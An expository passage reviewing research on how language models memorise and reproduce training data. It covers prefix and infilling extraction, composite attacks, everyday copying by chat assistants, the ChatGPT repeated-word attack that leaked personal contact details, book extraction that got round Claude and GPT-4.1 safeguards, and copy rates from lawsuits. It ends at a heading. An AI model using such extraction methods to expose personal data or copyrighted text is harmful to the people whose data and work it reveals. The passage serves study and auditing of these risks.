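Xu and colleagues tested whether the cause was the special marker that signals the start of a document during training. They retrained the smallest model so that it could not use this marker. Recall from the start of a segment barely changed, so the opening words themselves were enough to cue the rest. This resembles the theoretical case in which one improbable opening token blocks a whole passage, but here the model needs more of the opening.

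The experiment does not keep the passage completely fixed, because a prefix that starts later also has a later continuation. Every copy of a segment began at the same position in the text the model processed at once. In ordinary training, copies of a popular text may start at many different positions, which could make a model less dependent on one opening. Even so, an auditor who tests only the beginnings of documents could overestimate how easily the model reproduces the middle, and one who starts at an arbitrary sentence could miss a text that the model can reproduce from its first line.

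### Combining the results of many prompts

If each prompt brings out a slightly different set of passages, a single prompt gives an incomplete count. More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2025), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, measured how much the count rises when results from several prompts and model versions are combined. They call this composite discoverable memorisation:

composite result = 1 if any tested combination of prompt and model version produces the passage, and 0 otherwise

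The researchers drew 100,000 sequences from the data that the Pythia models had seen in their first 100,000 training steps, and tested only versions saved after that point, so every version had trained on every sequence. Each sequence was 2,049 tokens long, and the target was always the 50 tokens after the midpoint. The prompt was the text just before the midpoint, so a longer prompt started earlier in the sequence but had the same target. The standard test used a 50-token prompt and one saved version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

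Longer prompts extracted more on average, but prompts of ten different lengths together extracted noticeably more than the longest, 500 tokens, did alone. Some passages came out after a short prompt but not after a longer one that contained it. Deleting random tokens, masking them, and putting random characters in front of the prompt each reduced extraction considerably, yet the damaged prompts still produced some passages that the intact ones had missed. Overall, changes to the prompt increased the amount extracted by more than 20%. Someone who has the 500-token prompt can make all the others from it without any new information.

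Access to more model versions had a larger effect: combining versions saved at different points in training raised the extraction rate to more than 1.5 times that of a single version. Combining any two of the three factors (prompt length, model size and training stage) gave two to three times the rate of the standard test, and combining all three gave somewhat more. The 6.9-billion-parameter model produced many passages that the 12-billion-parameter model did not, and leaving out the largest model barely changed the combined total. OLMo 7B showed the same pattern across ten prompt lengths and eleven saved versions. Pythia models trained on deduplicated data disclosed less, but combining results still raised their rates.

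To test for personal details, the researchers selected 2,000 items in the Pile, such as contact information, and gave the models the text that came before each one. They counted an item as recovered if it appeared in the first 100 tokens of output. The best single test recovered 22.16% of the items. Combining results across model sizes raised this to 30.97%, and across training stages to 33.07%.

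We can learn little about a single commercial chatbot from the largest gains, because they require several versions of a model trained on the same data. Pythia's versions even saw it in the same order. For a fixed set of weights, the relevant figure is the gain from changing the prompt. The comparison of resources also gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage. More and colleagues report that a well-chosen mixture of tests that each use few resources extracts more than one resource-intensive test with the same total, but they chose the best mixture by trying every combination. An attacker would have to guess the mixture in advance or learn it from other data.

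### Why a combined count needs its own check

Adding another test to a composite count can never lower the total or the number of false positives, so a higher total does not by itself show that the test found more memorised passages. If each prompt produces false positives for 0.1% of unseen passages, ten prompts together could produce them for up to 1%. The combined rate would usually be lower, since a passage that is predictable under one prompt tends to be predictable under the others, but *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* does not measure it. The workshop paper *Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?* found that stronger extraction tests often identify more passages but also tend to have higher false-positive rates. At the same false-positive rate, some of the more computationally intensive tests identified fewer passages than simpler ones.

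The Pythia study used 50-token targets and exact matching, so few of its successes are likely to be due to chance. But a yes-or-no test exaggerates the differences between prompts. Suppose the true token at one point in the passage has a probability of 0.49 after one prompt and 0.51 after another, and one other token has nearly all the remaining probability. Greedy decoding fails after the first prompt and succeeds after the second, though someone sampling from the model would hardly notice a difference. Some of the passages that only one prompt length could extract may be like this. Generation probabilities would distinguish them from passages like the Keats ode, where the prompt made a large difference.

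Exact matching also misses some of the training data that models output. When the team lengthened the target to 500 tokens and accepted outputs at least 95% similar to the original, the extraction rate doubled. So the composite study shows that testing with one prompt underestimates extraction, but its totals combine real differences between prompts with the effects of requiring an exact match.

### Filling gaps anywhere in a text

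All these tests ask a model to continue a text, because ordinary language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model instead learns to restore random tokens hidden from its training texts. To write, it starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. A tester can therefore hide any part of a training passage and ask the model to restore it from the surrounding text. Researchers call this infilling extraction, and the prefix test is the special case in which all the blanks are at the end.

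Diffusion models seem to disclose much less than ordinary ones on a prefix test. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model of each kind on the same data, then fine-tuned both on the Enron emails. They used 3,000 prompts, each made up of the 100 tokens before an email address, and counted the addresses that each model would produce with at least 50% probability within 10,000 attempts. The ordinary model would produce 213 and the diffusion model 16. For phone numbers, the counts were 5 and 0.

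The result for a diffusion model also depends on how many blanks it fills at once. Suppose a two-token gap could hold either of two equally likely addresses. If the model fills both blanks at the same time, it chooses each token separately and may combine half of one address with half of the other, so the chance of getting the true address is one in four. If it fills one blank first, that token determines which address it completes, and the chance is one in two. Luo and colleagues prove that using more steps never lowers the chance of exact recovery, provided that the order of filling stays the same and extra correct context never makes the right answer less likely. In their test of LLaDA 8B, a larger diffusion model, filling all the blanks at once recovered 9 addresses, while filling them one by one recovered 179.

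Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, changed the position of the blanks. They fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, on 10,000 sequences from the Pile for five passes. In each 100-token passage they took from this data, they revealed 50 tokens and hid the other 50.

| Tokens revealed | LLaDA 8B, passages restored exactly | Dream 7B, passages restored exactly |
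|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Last 50 | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| First 25 and last 25 | 0.41% | 0.14% |
| Middle 50 | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| 50 at random positions | 0.37% | 0.11% |

With the same amount of text revealed, showing both ends was more than twice as effective as showing only the beginning. The order was similar with a fine-tuning method that changes fewer weights. However, all the rates are below 1%, and the hidden tokens differ between rows, so the difference may partly be due to some parts of a passage being easier to restore. The amount of text restored can also be misleading. With random gaps, LLaDA got 56% of the individual tokens right, mostly because they could be inferred from neighbouring words, but it restored few complete passages.

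The effect was larger for email addresses. In 100-token passages from the Enron emails with half the text revealed, LLaDA recovered 1.95% of the hidden addresses when the revealed text was at the beginning of the passage and 6.33% when it was split between both ends. Wang and Asokan then considered someone who has a redacted copy of the training data, for example after a court-ordered release, and wants to restore the redacted names and numbers. LLaDA recovered 40.5% of the addresses when given everything except the address, compared with 16.3% when given only the text before it.

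Before fine-tuning, LLaDA restored 1.4% of the addresses, and Wang and Asokan take the increase as proof that the recovered addresses are memorised. But fine-tuning on Enron emails also teaches a model how the company formed its addresses, so it may be able to work out an employee's address from their name elsewhere in the message. Testing the model on Enron messages left out of the fine-tuning data would show how much of the 40.5% comes from memorisation. The blanks also show how many tokens the address has, which a real redaction might not. Phone numbers are harder to guess from a name, and their recovery rose from 0.3% to 28.9%.

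A prefix test can underestimate ordinary models too, because it leaves out the text that comes after the memorised passage. Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the same emails, produced 35.9% of the addresses when given only the preceding text. Wang and Asokan then had it generate 16 candidates for each address, added the text that follows the address in the original, and kept the candidate that made the whole passage most probable. This raised recovery by 14 percentage points, to about 50%, which was better than either diffusion model.

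Diffusion models can also work backwards from an answer to a question. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaDA on 10,000 exchanges between users and an assistant, then tested it on short exchanges, with at most 100 tokens each in the message and the reply. LLaDA restored 3.36% of the users' messages exactly from the replies alone, and 10.32% of the replies from the messages. Someone who has only a published reply might therefore recover the private question behind it, if the exchange was in the training data. As with the emails, the researchers fine-tuned the models on several passes over a small dataset, because the original training data of LLaDA and Dream is not public. The rates for text from ordinary training could be much lower.

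### Prompts that contain none of the training text

Nearly all these experiments prompt the model with part of the passage to be extracted. They show that an unforeseen change to such a prompt, such as a fetched document, a missing token or a later starting point, can stop the model from reproducing the passage or cause it to do so. They provide much less evidence about prompts that contain no part of the passage. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found that ordinary sentences produced far less training text than true prefixes did, though generating without any prompt produced about as much as true prefixes.

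Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, search for other prompts directly. They reason that a search may happen to find one prompt for almost any sentence, as it did for the basketball player's remark that Llama 2 could not have seen, but that only a memorised text should have many. To count as different, two prompts must be sufficiently far apart in meaning, according to a program that compares sentences. The number of prompts required is

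required prompts = memorisation score × length of the passage, rounded up

The memorisation score is higher when the model can continue the passage correctly from a short part of its opening. A 50-token passage with a score of 0.2 needs ten different prompts. Dang and Mohaisen report that their searches consistently succeeded for memorised passages and almost never succeeded for others.

The rule is weakest for passages with low scores. With a score of 0.01, the same passage needs only one prompt, which brings back the original problem that one successful search proves little. The score is also calculated from the true text, so an auditor needs a copy of the passage before searching. A prompt that a program has optimised for one known target may look nothing like what a person would type.

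A tester who knows the passage can therefore try many prompts to elicit it, but cannot easily find out which passages an unrelated prompt will elicit. Testers could not have used any of these designs to predict that ChatGPT would output training data when asked to repeat a single word, because nothing in that request indicated what text would follow.

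## What models reproduce when no one is trying to extract anything

Most of the experiments so far measure capability, meaning whether some prompt can make the model produce a passage the researcher has picked. Propensity is how often a model reproduces training text for users who aren't looking for it, such as someone asking a chatbot for a cover letter. To measure it, researchers have to collect outputs from prompts that weren't written to extract anything, then search the training data for matching passages.

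Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech measured both capability and propensity on the same models in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*

### Searching a whole training corpus

They chose three base models with public training data. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained further on a mix of one third Common Pile and two thirds Dynaword, a Danish collection. OLMo 3 32B comes from a different developer and was trained on Dolma 3, about 6 trillion tokens of mostly web text. They compared DFM Decoder's outputs with both of its collections and the other models' outputs with one each, for a total of four model-corpus pairs.

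For each position in an output, their search program finds the longest run of tokens starting there that occurs word for word in the corpus. It needs an index of the whole corpus, which for Dolma 3 takes 52 terabytes. Every match it reports is in the training data, but short matches can be coincidences. The team's own test sentences, which were not in the training data, had matches averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens and never longer than 49. The results below therefore count only matches of at least 50 tokens and leave out those that merely repeat one phrase.

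Each model received five kinds of input:

- no prompt, only the marker that begins a document
- one common word
- an everyday sentence from a collection written by volunteers
- a sentence from a source outside the training data, chosen to resemble it
- the first 50 tokens of a random training document (a true prefix).

An everyday sentence that appears in the training data can act as a prefix, so the team removed all such sentences. For Dolma 3, they removed 826 of 2,000. They then generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens for each combination of input type and pair, or 200,000 in total. The table gives the share of outputs with a long match.

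| Model and corpus | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Similar sentence | True prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3 32B, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

Even when prompted with the sentences that resembled the training data, the models produced far fewer long matches than with true prefixes. With no prompt, three of the four model-dataset pairs produced more long matches than with true prefixes. The exception is DFM Decoder on Common Pile, because that model mostly writes Danish when it has no prompt.

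Barmina and colleagues combine the two kinds of measurement in a propensity score:

propensity score = rate without deliberate extraction / (rate without deliberate extraction + rate with true prefixes)

For Comma with similar sentences, the score is 2.1 / (2.1 + 13.6), or 0.13. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, it is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. The score doesn't measure how much a model reproduces, because it is 0.5 whenever the two rates are equal, whether they are 20% or 0.02%. It is also unstable when the rates are low. Rates of 0.2% and 0.4% give 0.33, but raising the first to 0.3% gives 0.43.

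### Why an empty prompt can match a deliberate attempt

In the prefix test, the researchers choose which document the model has to continue, and the model has not memorised most random documents. Without a prompt, the model's own probabilities determine what it writes, and they favour kinds of text that were common in training. The team sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which strengthens this preference by making probable tokens even more probable. A token ten times as likely as another becomes about 27 times as likely.

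An unfamiliar sentence has the opposite effect, because no training document continues from exactly that point. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, found a similar difference in the SmolLM models, which have up to 1.7 billion parameters and public training data. Text that these models wrote without a prompt was closer to the training data than text they wrote to continue 1,000-token human-written passages. The paper's explanation is that a prompt narrows the range of topics, while unprompted text reflects the training data more directly. The study compared meaning rather than wording, so it doesn't show how much the models copied.

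Part of the difference may come from which text the search program examined. Licences and standard notices often appear at the top of a document. With no prompt, the model writes that opening itself, and the program searches it. With a true prefix, the first 50 tokens are in the prompt, and the program doesn't search them.

The type of text also matters, especially for OLMo 3. About 82% of its unprompted outputs looked like code, compared with 16% of its outputs after true prefixes. Among outputs that did not look like code, the rates of long matches were much closer, at 8.7% without a prompt and 6.3% with a true prefix.

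The team examined 100 matching outputs for each model and input type, focusing on the longest. Without a prompt, Comma mostly produced software licences, code and standard web pages, and OLMo 3 mostly produced coding exercises. In Danish, DFM Decoder reproduced formulaic notices of sales and auctions from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. Everyday sentences used as prompts sometimes led to Bible passages, and academic sentences to open-access licence notices.

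### Long matches that occur only once

Most, but not all, of this text has many copies in the training data. When the team counted only matches that occur there once, Comma produced them in 6.6% of unprompted outputs, compared with 5.1% after true prefixes. (A separate breakdown, by the longest match in each output, gives about half these rates, with the unprompted rate still higher.) For OLMo 3, both rates were about 0.4%.

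One likely reason a model would reproduce text that appears only once in its training data is that the count covers only exact copies, and the passage may have many near-duplicates. Another is that a long match can begin with common text and continue into something rarer. Among Comma's unprompted outputs with a long match, the first 50 tokens of the longest match occurred only once in the training data in 18% of cases, while the complete match occurred only once in 50%. A standard licence followed by a particular project's details would fit this pattern.

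Text without copies also makes up most of the corpus. Of the 1,000 passages that Barmina and colleagues sampled from Common Pile for the prefix test, 938 occurred exactly once. Even if each such passage is very unlikely to appear in the output, there are so many that some will. The team did not test how much each of these reasons contributes, or check whether the single-copy matches contained anything private. But reproducing a document that exists in only one place is much more worrying than reproducing a licence.

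### Ordinary requests to chat assistants

These three are base models, but most people use aligned ones. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave 3,696 ordinary requests to commercial and open assistants, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. The requests covered 15 tasks, including writing short stories, travel blogs, film reviews, recommendation letters, tutorials and encyclopedia articles.

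The developers of these models have not published their training data, so the team searched 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They counted a match when at least 50 consecutive characters of an output, only about a dozen tokens, appeared verbatim in that text, and they discounted text that the output shared with the request. The overlap rate is the share of an output's characters that fall within these matches.

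Average overlap ranged from about 7% for Gemini 1.5 to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus, and it depended strongly on the task. Encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27%, while half of the short stories had no match. Every model's explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as its creative writing.

Many of the matches are stock phrases that two people could easily write independently. Others are distinctive, such as a fragment about microwave frequencies that appears on only a handful of web pages. News articles provide some evidence of memorisation. Overlap was almost twice as high for requests about events before the model's training cutoff as for requests about later events, although the test used only 20 requests of each kind.

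Longer matches are stronger evidence but much rarer. About 2.5% of outputs contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server. For six of the nine models, the longest match contained code, though none of the requests explicitly asked for a program.

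### How much people overlap with the web

People also write sentences that already exist online, so Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted after the models' training cutoffs. The median human text had no overlap in any of the three categories. The models' median overlap varied by task and reached 7.5%.

The average overlap for film reviews written by people was more than 7%, but much of this came from plagiarism. The team checked 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap and found that 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from elsewhere.

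The comparison shows that the assistants' wording is less original than people's, but it does not show that every match is memorised, because a model that tends to use common phrasing would also overlap more with the web. In both human writing and the assistants' outputs, a small language model could predict the matched fragments more easily than the unmatched ones.

### Asking the model not to copy

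A developer can put instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. Aerni and colleagues tested a system prompt that told models to write completely original text. On the subset of tasks they repeated, average overlap fell from about 16% to about 6% for the Llama 3.1 models, and it fell by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. A general assistant prompt that did not mention copying had a smaller effect. With either prompt, some outputs still contained matches of 600 to 700 characters.

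In a later test of creative writing, an instruction not to copy barely helped. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) studied Tulu 3 8B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the share of its 11-grams (runs of 11 consecutive words or word pieces) that also occurred in the Pile. The instruction reduced this share only from 8.7% to 8.4%. It had a larger effect on quotations that users requested. The share of well-known books and poems that the model could quote fell from 28.0% to 17.3%. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since creative writing has little overlap to begin with and this is one small model, but the instruction may work much better for some assistants than for others.

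### Newer evidence on alignment

Aerni and colleagues tested assistants from 2024, which newer models have since replaced. Later studies address the narrower question of whether training a model to be an assistant makes it copy less in everyday use. Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The score for copying in creative writing was 17.3% for the base model, 15.0% after training on example conversations, and 8.7% after the full alignment process.

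In the prefix test, the share of book passages that the model closely reproduced fell from 16.0% to 1.2% after alignment, a much larger reduction than in creative writing. For web text, the share fell only from 33.4% to 19.9%. A developer who tested only with book prefixes would therefore overestimate how much alignment reduces copying when someone asks for a story.

Two other studies also found more original text after alignment. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) found that the aligned version of OLMo 7B used more original word sequences than the base version on all three tasks tested. Davydov and colleagues found that the aligned SmolLM models' answers were generally less similar in meaning to the training data. They counted only correct answers, to avoid rewarding nonsense, but the filter was imperfect. In one published example, the aligned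 model's answer that swallowed gum can cause a blockage was counted as correct, although the reference answer is that the gum passes through the digestive system.

The aligned behaviour also depends on the chat template. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 outputs from 16 open models, all with some training after the base stage. They left out the template and used short openings that named no topic. The models often asked what the user wanted when given a template, but without one they wrote at length, and what they wrote varied by model family. More than half of the outputs from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were about programming or mathematics, while Llama models wrote more fiction.

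Some Llama outputs got stuck repeating working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. A working link is hard to guess unless the account name is common, so memorisation is a plausible explanation, but Kwon and Zou did not trace the links to training data. The study shows that an aligned model can return to its default content when the template is missing, but it does not show how much of that content is copied from training data.

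### Programming with existing code

Programmers often give an assistant more context than a one-line request, and some of that context may come from training data. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking GPT-4 Turbo to write 7,347 Java methods (small units of a program) from their names, inputs and descriptions. The methods came from public projects whose licences restrict reuse. A plagiarism detector then compared the model's versions with the originals.

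With only this description, the detector flagged 239 methods, or about 3.5% of those analysed. When the prompt also included the rest of the original file's code, the detector flagged 675, or nearly 10%. A programmer who has already accepted some copied code may therefore be more likely to receive the rest. When the prompt asked the model not to copy any known implementation, there was no sign that it could tell when it was reproducing licensed code.

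The detector measures similarity, so some of these cases may not involve memorisation. The surrounding code shows which variables and functions are available, so two programmers could fill the gap in much the same way. Running the same test on projects written after the model was trained would show how often the model produces similar code without having memorised it.

### Comparing the two designs

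The figure of up to 15% for chat assistants and the 9.0% to 13.6% for true prefixes measure different things. The first is the share of characters inside matches of about a dozen tokens. The second is the share of outputs with at least one match of 50 tokens, which Aerni and colleagues put at 150 to 200 characters. About 2.5% of the assistants' outputs had a match of at least 100 characters, so fewer than 2.5% would have had a 50-token match. That rate is roughly in line with the results for ordinary sentences in base models.

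A search of the complete training data finds every exact match, in any document. When prompted with true prefixes from training documents, the three base models produced the same document's next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, so most of their long matches came from other documents. A standard prefix test would have missed those matches because it checks only the original document's continuation. A web snapshot misses books, private data and anything published after its collection date, so Aerni and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound. The snapshot can also contain pages that a particular model never saw. But it is the only option for most commercial models, and searches of complete training data have so far covered only base models.

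Neither set of test prompts is a random sample of what people type. Aerni and colleagues partly made up for this by searching 72,839 replies from two public collections of real conversations, and found similar overlap rates. Those conversations involved even older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and the team kept only first replies that were in English and at least 500 characters long. The sample may not represent conversations with a commercial chatbot today, in which customers also write longer prompts and upload documents.

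### Why a low average does not protect a particular passage

After true prefixes, Comma produced the correct next 50 tokens in 2.15% of outputs. All of these correct outputs came from just 3.1% of the passages. For those passages, about seven in ten outputs were correct, while the remaining passages had no correct outputs in ten attempts each.

The number of copies in the corpus explains part of the difference. Outputs were correct 48.5% of the time for the 26 passages that occurred at least ten times, and 0.9% of the time for the 938 that occurred once. The owner of a passage would need to know which group it belongs to, and the average doesn't show that.

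An average over everyday prompts hides differences between requests. If a model always recites a particular article to the few people who ask about it, those recitations add almost nothing to the overall rate.

Barmina and colleagues warn that a low propensity score is not evidence that a given document is safe. Their prompts also left out requests that mention a document's title, author or topic without quoting it. Such requests are common in everyday use and may lead a model to reproduce a passage that an unrelated sentence would not.

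## Deployed systems: extraction tests, incidents and court records

In July 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities noticed that ChatGPT sometimes printed text written by other people when a user asked it to repeat one word over and over. The request named no document, author or topic. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of this text was training data, including real people's contact details.

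### The repeated word

The team tested gpt-3.5-turbo, an aligned model that OpenAI offered through ChatGPT. They first adapted a method that had worked on base models, giving the model short random snippets and asking it to copy and continue them. The model appeared safe in this test, with only 0.02% of its 50 million output tokens belonging to a memorised passage of at least 50 tokens. The figure was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that continues text instead of chatting.

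When the researchers asked the model to repeat a word, it typically did so several hundred times and then began to write something else. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from training data. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages with $200 worth of queries. They put the rate of copying at 150 times that of their first method, or about 3% of tokens. That first method had failed, so the comparison doesn't measure the increase over everyday use.

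OpenAI had not published the model's training data, so the team built a substitute by combining four public training datasets into nine terabytes of text. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens matched this text exactly and the passage was varied enough to exclude things like number lists. To choose that length, they searched the datasets for text from news articles written after the datasets were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that length to be safe. Checking outputs against the nine terabytes still missed many copied passages. When the team looked up 494 outputs by hand on Google, they found 150 online, compared with 70 in the nine terabytes.

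The longest passage, from a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long. Others came from novels, poems, computer code and research papers. The team also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found that 16.9% contained personal information that matched the web text. One output reproduced a person's email signature with their contact details. These percentages apply only to this kind of request.

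The researchers told OpenAI about the problem on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. In their paper, they thank OpenAI for helping to mitigate the problem but do not describe what the company changed. Blocking such requests would leave the memorised text in the weights.

A further experiment shows why ordinary testing had not revealed the problem. The team ran the prefix test on the 1,000 longest passages that the chat model had produced, supplying all but the last 50 tokens of each. The chat model completed 3.5% of them exactly and came close on another 4%, while the instruct model completed 75%. A prefix test on the chat model would therefore have missed more than 90% of the passages that model had already produced.

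Prefix tests can miss memorised text in base models too. Untargeted prompts extracted 2,417 of the sequences examined in GPT-Neo 6B, but the model did not reproduce 618 of those when prompted with their prefixes under greedy decoding.

### Why repetition led to training text

For training, developers join many documents into one long sequence, with a special marker between them. The model learns to ignore the text before the marker and start afresh. Nasr and colleagues suspected that repeating one token many times has a similar effect. In Meta's open model LLaMA 7B, they found that the more often they repeated a token, the more closely part of its internal representation resembled that of the marker at the start of a document.

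If this is right, the model ends up in much the same position as a base model with no prompt. In Barmina and colleagues' experiments, base models often produced long copied passages when given no prompt.

Yona and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the effect to specific components inside open models. These components produce an attention sink, a pattern in which language models tend to give the first token of a text far more weight than its content justifies. Long repetitions disrupt the components because the model starts to treat the repeated tokens like a first token. Some sequences without repetition also caused this disruption. The researchers found a small change to the network that prevents it.

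Neither team could examine ChatGPT's weights, so the link to ChatGPT is inferred from its behaviour. The chat model stopped repeating a word only when the word was a single token. In the instruct model, whose probabilities the team could see, the chance of another repetition fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions of a one-token word. For words of two or three tokens, the chance stayed above 99% after several thousand repetitions. A mechanism triggered by a run of identical tokens would produce this difference.

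The mechanism explains why a model stops repeating a word, but not why it then outputs training data. LLaMA 7B also stopped repeating but did not output training data, and the request did not work on any other commercial model that Nasr and colleagues tried. One word produced 164 times as much training text as another. The team speculated that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on the same data many times, which would make it memorise more, but they could not check.

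### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether commercial systems would reproduce much longer texts. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books from four models. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. As a control, they added a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs.

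For each book, researchers gave the model a sentence or two from the opening and asked it to continue. If the continuation was roughly right, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers used an automated method to get round the models' safeguards.

The outputs often differed from the book in small ways, so the team measured near-verbatim recall:

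near-verbatim recall = words in long matching blocks / words in the book

A block counts only if it contains at least 100 words that match the book in the same order, with only small gaps between them. The words in the gaps do not count. This rule excludes short phrases that a model could produce by chance, but it also misses passages reproduced out of order. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

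| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. In most of the other experiments, recall was 10% or less. None of the models got past the first step with the control or with *The Duchess War*, a historical romance. Grok reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that is still about 3,700 words.

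Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models. Each figure comes from a single run, and the team tuned the settings separately for each model to extract as much as possible. GPT-4.1's score is low partly because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. It sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one. The team recovered more text when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals.

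The only control was a single book, and it failed at the first step, so the team never applied the recall measure to a book the models could not have seen. Even so, a model that is given only the opening of a novel and continues it almost word for word for thousands of words must have learned that text in training.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies in September 2025. In December they found that the procedure still worked on some systems, though Anthropic had by then removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application. The tested models all date from 2025, and companies have since released newer ones. The results can't be assumed to apply to these later models, which may have memorised more text, have stronger safeguards, or both.

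### The 0.00012% rate

Extraction tests measure whether a model can reproduce training data. Lawsuits against OpenAI have produced counts of how often this happened across millions of real conversations. In September 2026, the company asked a federal court in New York to rule in its favour against the *New York Times* and four other groups of news publishers. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of word-for-word copying.

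On the same day, OpenAI filed a memorandum with the same title (2026) in a parallel case about 212 books, whose authors had run their own search.

| Who searched | For what | Conversations | Instances | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | News articles | 20 million | 24 | 0.00012% |
| OpenAI's expert | Books | 20 million | 14 | 0.00007% |
| The authors' side | Books | 108 million | 31 | 0.00003% |

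The rates are per conversation, but the 20 million conversations contained 95 million outputs, so the rate for books would be about 0.000015% per output. OpenAI also cites four rates from the news publishers' own experts, ranging from 0.000002% to 0.00011%. These can't all be shares of the 20 million conversations, since 0.000002% of 20 million is less than one conversation.

The copied passages were short. The longest news matches that OpenAI mentions had 29 and 43 words. Of the fourteen book excerpts, twelve had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. OpenAI adds that no excerpt exceeded 0.017% of a book, but for a 122-word excerpt to stay within that limit, the book would have to be more than twice as long as *A Game of Thrones*, so the percentage is probably a mistake.

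The rate over all conversations is low partly because few people ask ChatGPT about old news articles. OpenAI wrote in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the publishers conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with their claims about outputs, which leaves fewer than 2,000. If all 24 instances were among these, the rate there was at least 1.2%, ten thousand times the published rate. This estimate is rough because it depends on how the publishers decided which conversations were relevant.

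A low rate of copying can still produce many cases. *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that the sample of 20 million conversations was less than 0.05% of those OpenAI had stored, which implies a total of at least 40 billion. If the sample is representative, the stored conversations contain about 48,000 instances of copied news text.

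The minimum length of a match also affects the count. In *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that Microsoft searched 8.2 million conversations with its assistant Copilot, and that 59,545 of them, or 0.7%, shared at least 16 words with the publishers' content. A 16-word match may be a headline or a common quotation. Copilot can also search the web, and Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining regurgitation* that text copied from a fetched page looks identical to text from the model's weights. OpenAI similarly accuses the publishers in its own case of confusing pretraining with ChatGPT's web browsing, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

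OpenAI's rate describes a product with safeguards. The company lists four kinds:

- removing repeated text from the training data
- training settings that discourage memorisation
- training the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text
- a filter that checks outputs against selected training passages.

The training settings include dropout and weight decay, which did not reduce exposure in the small networks of *The Secret Sharer*. The filter matters more for interpreting the rate, because it can block a passage that the model would otherwise disclose. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced the filter. Searching these logs in the same way would give some idea of how much the filter blocks, though the models and users also changed.

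### Deliberate extraction in the same lawsuits

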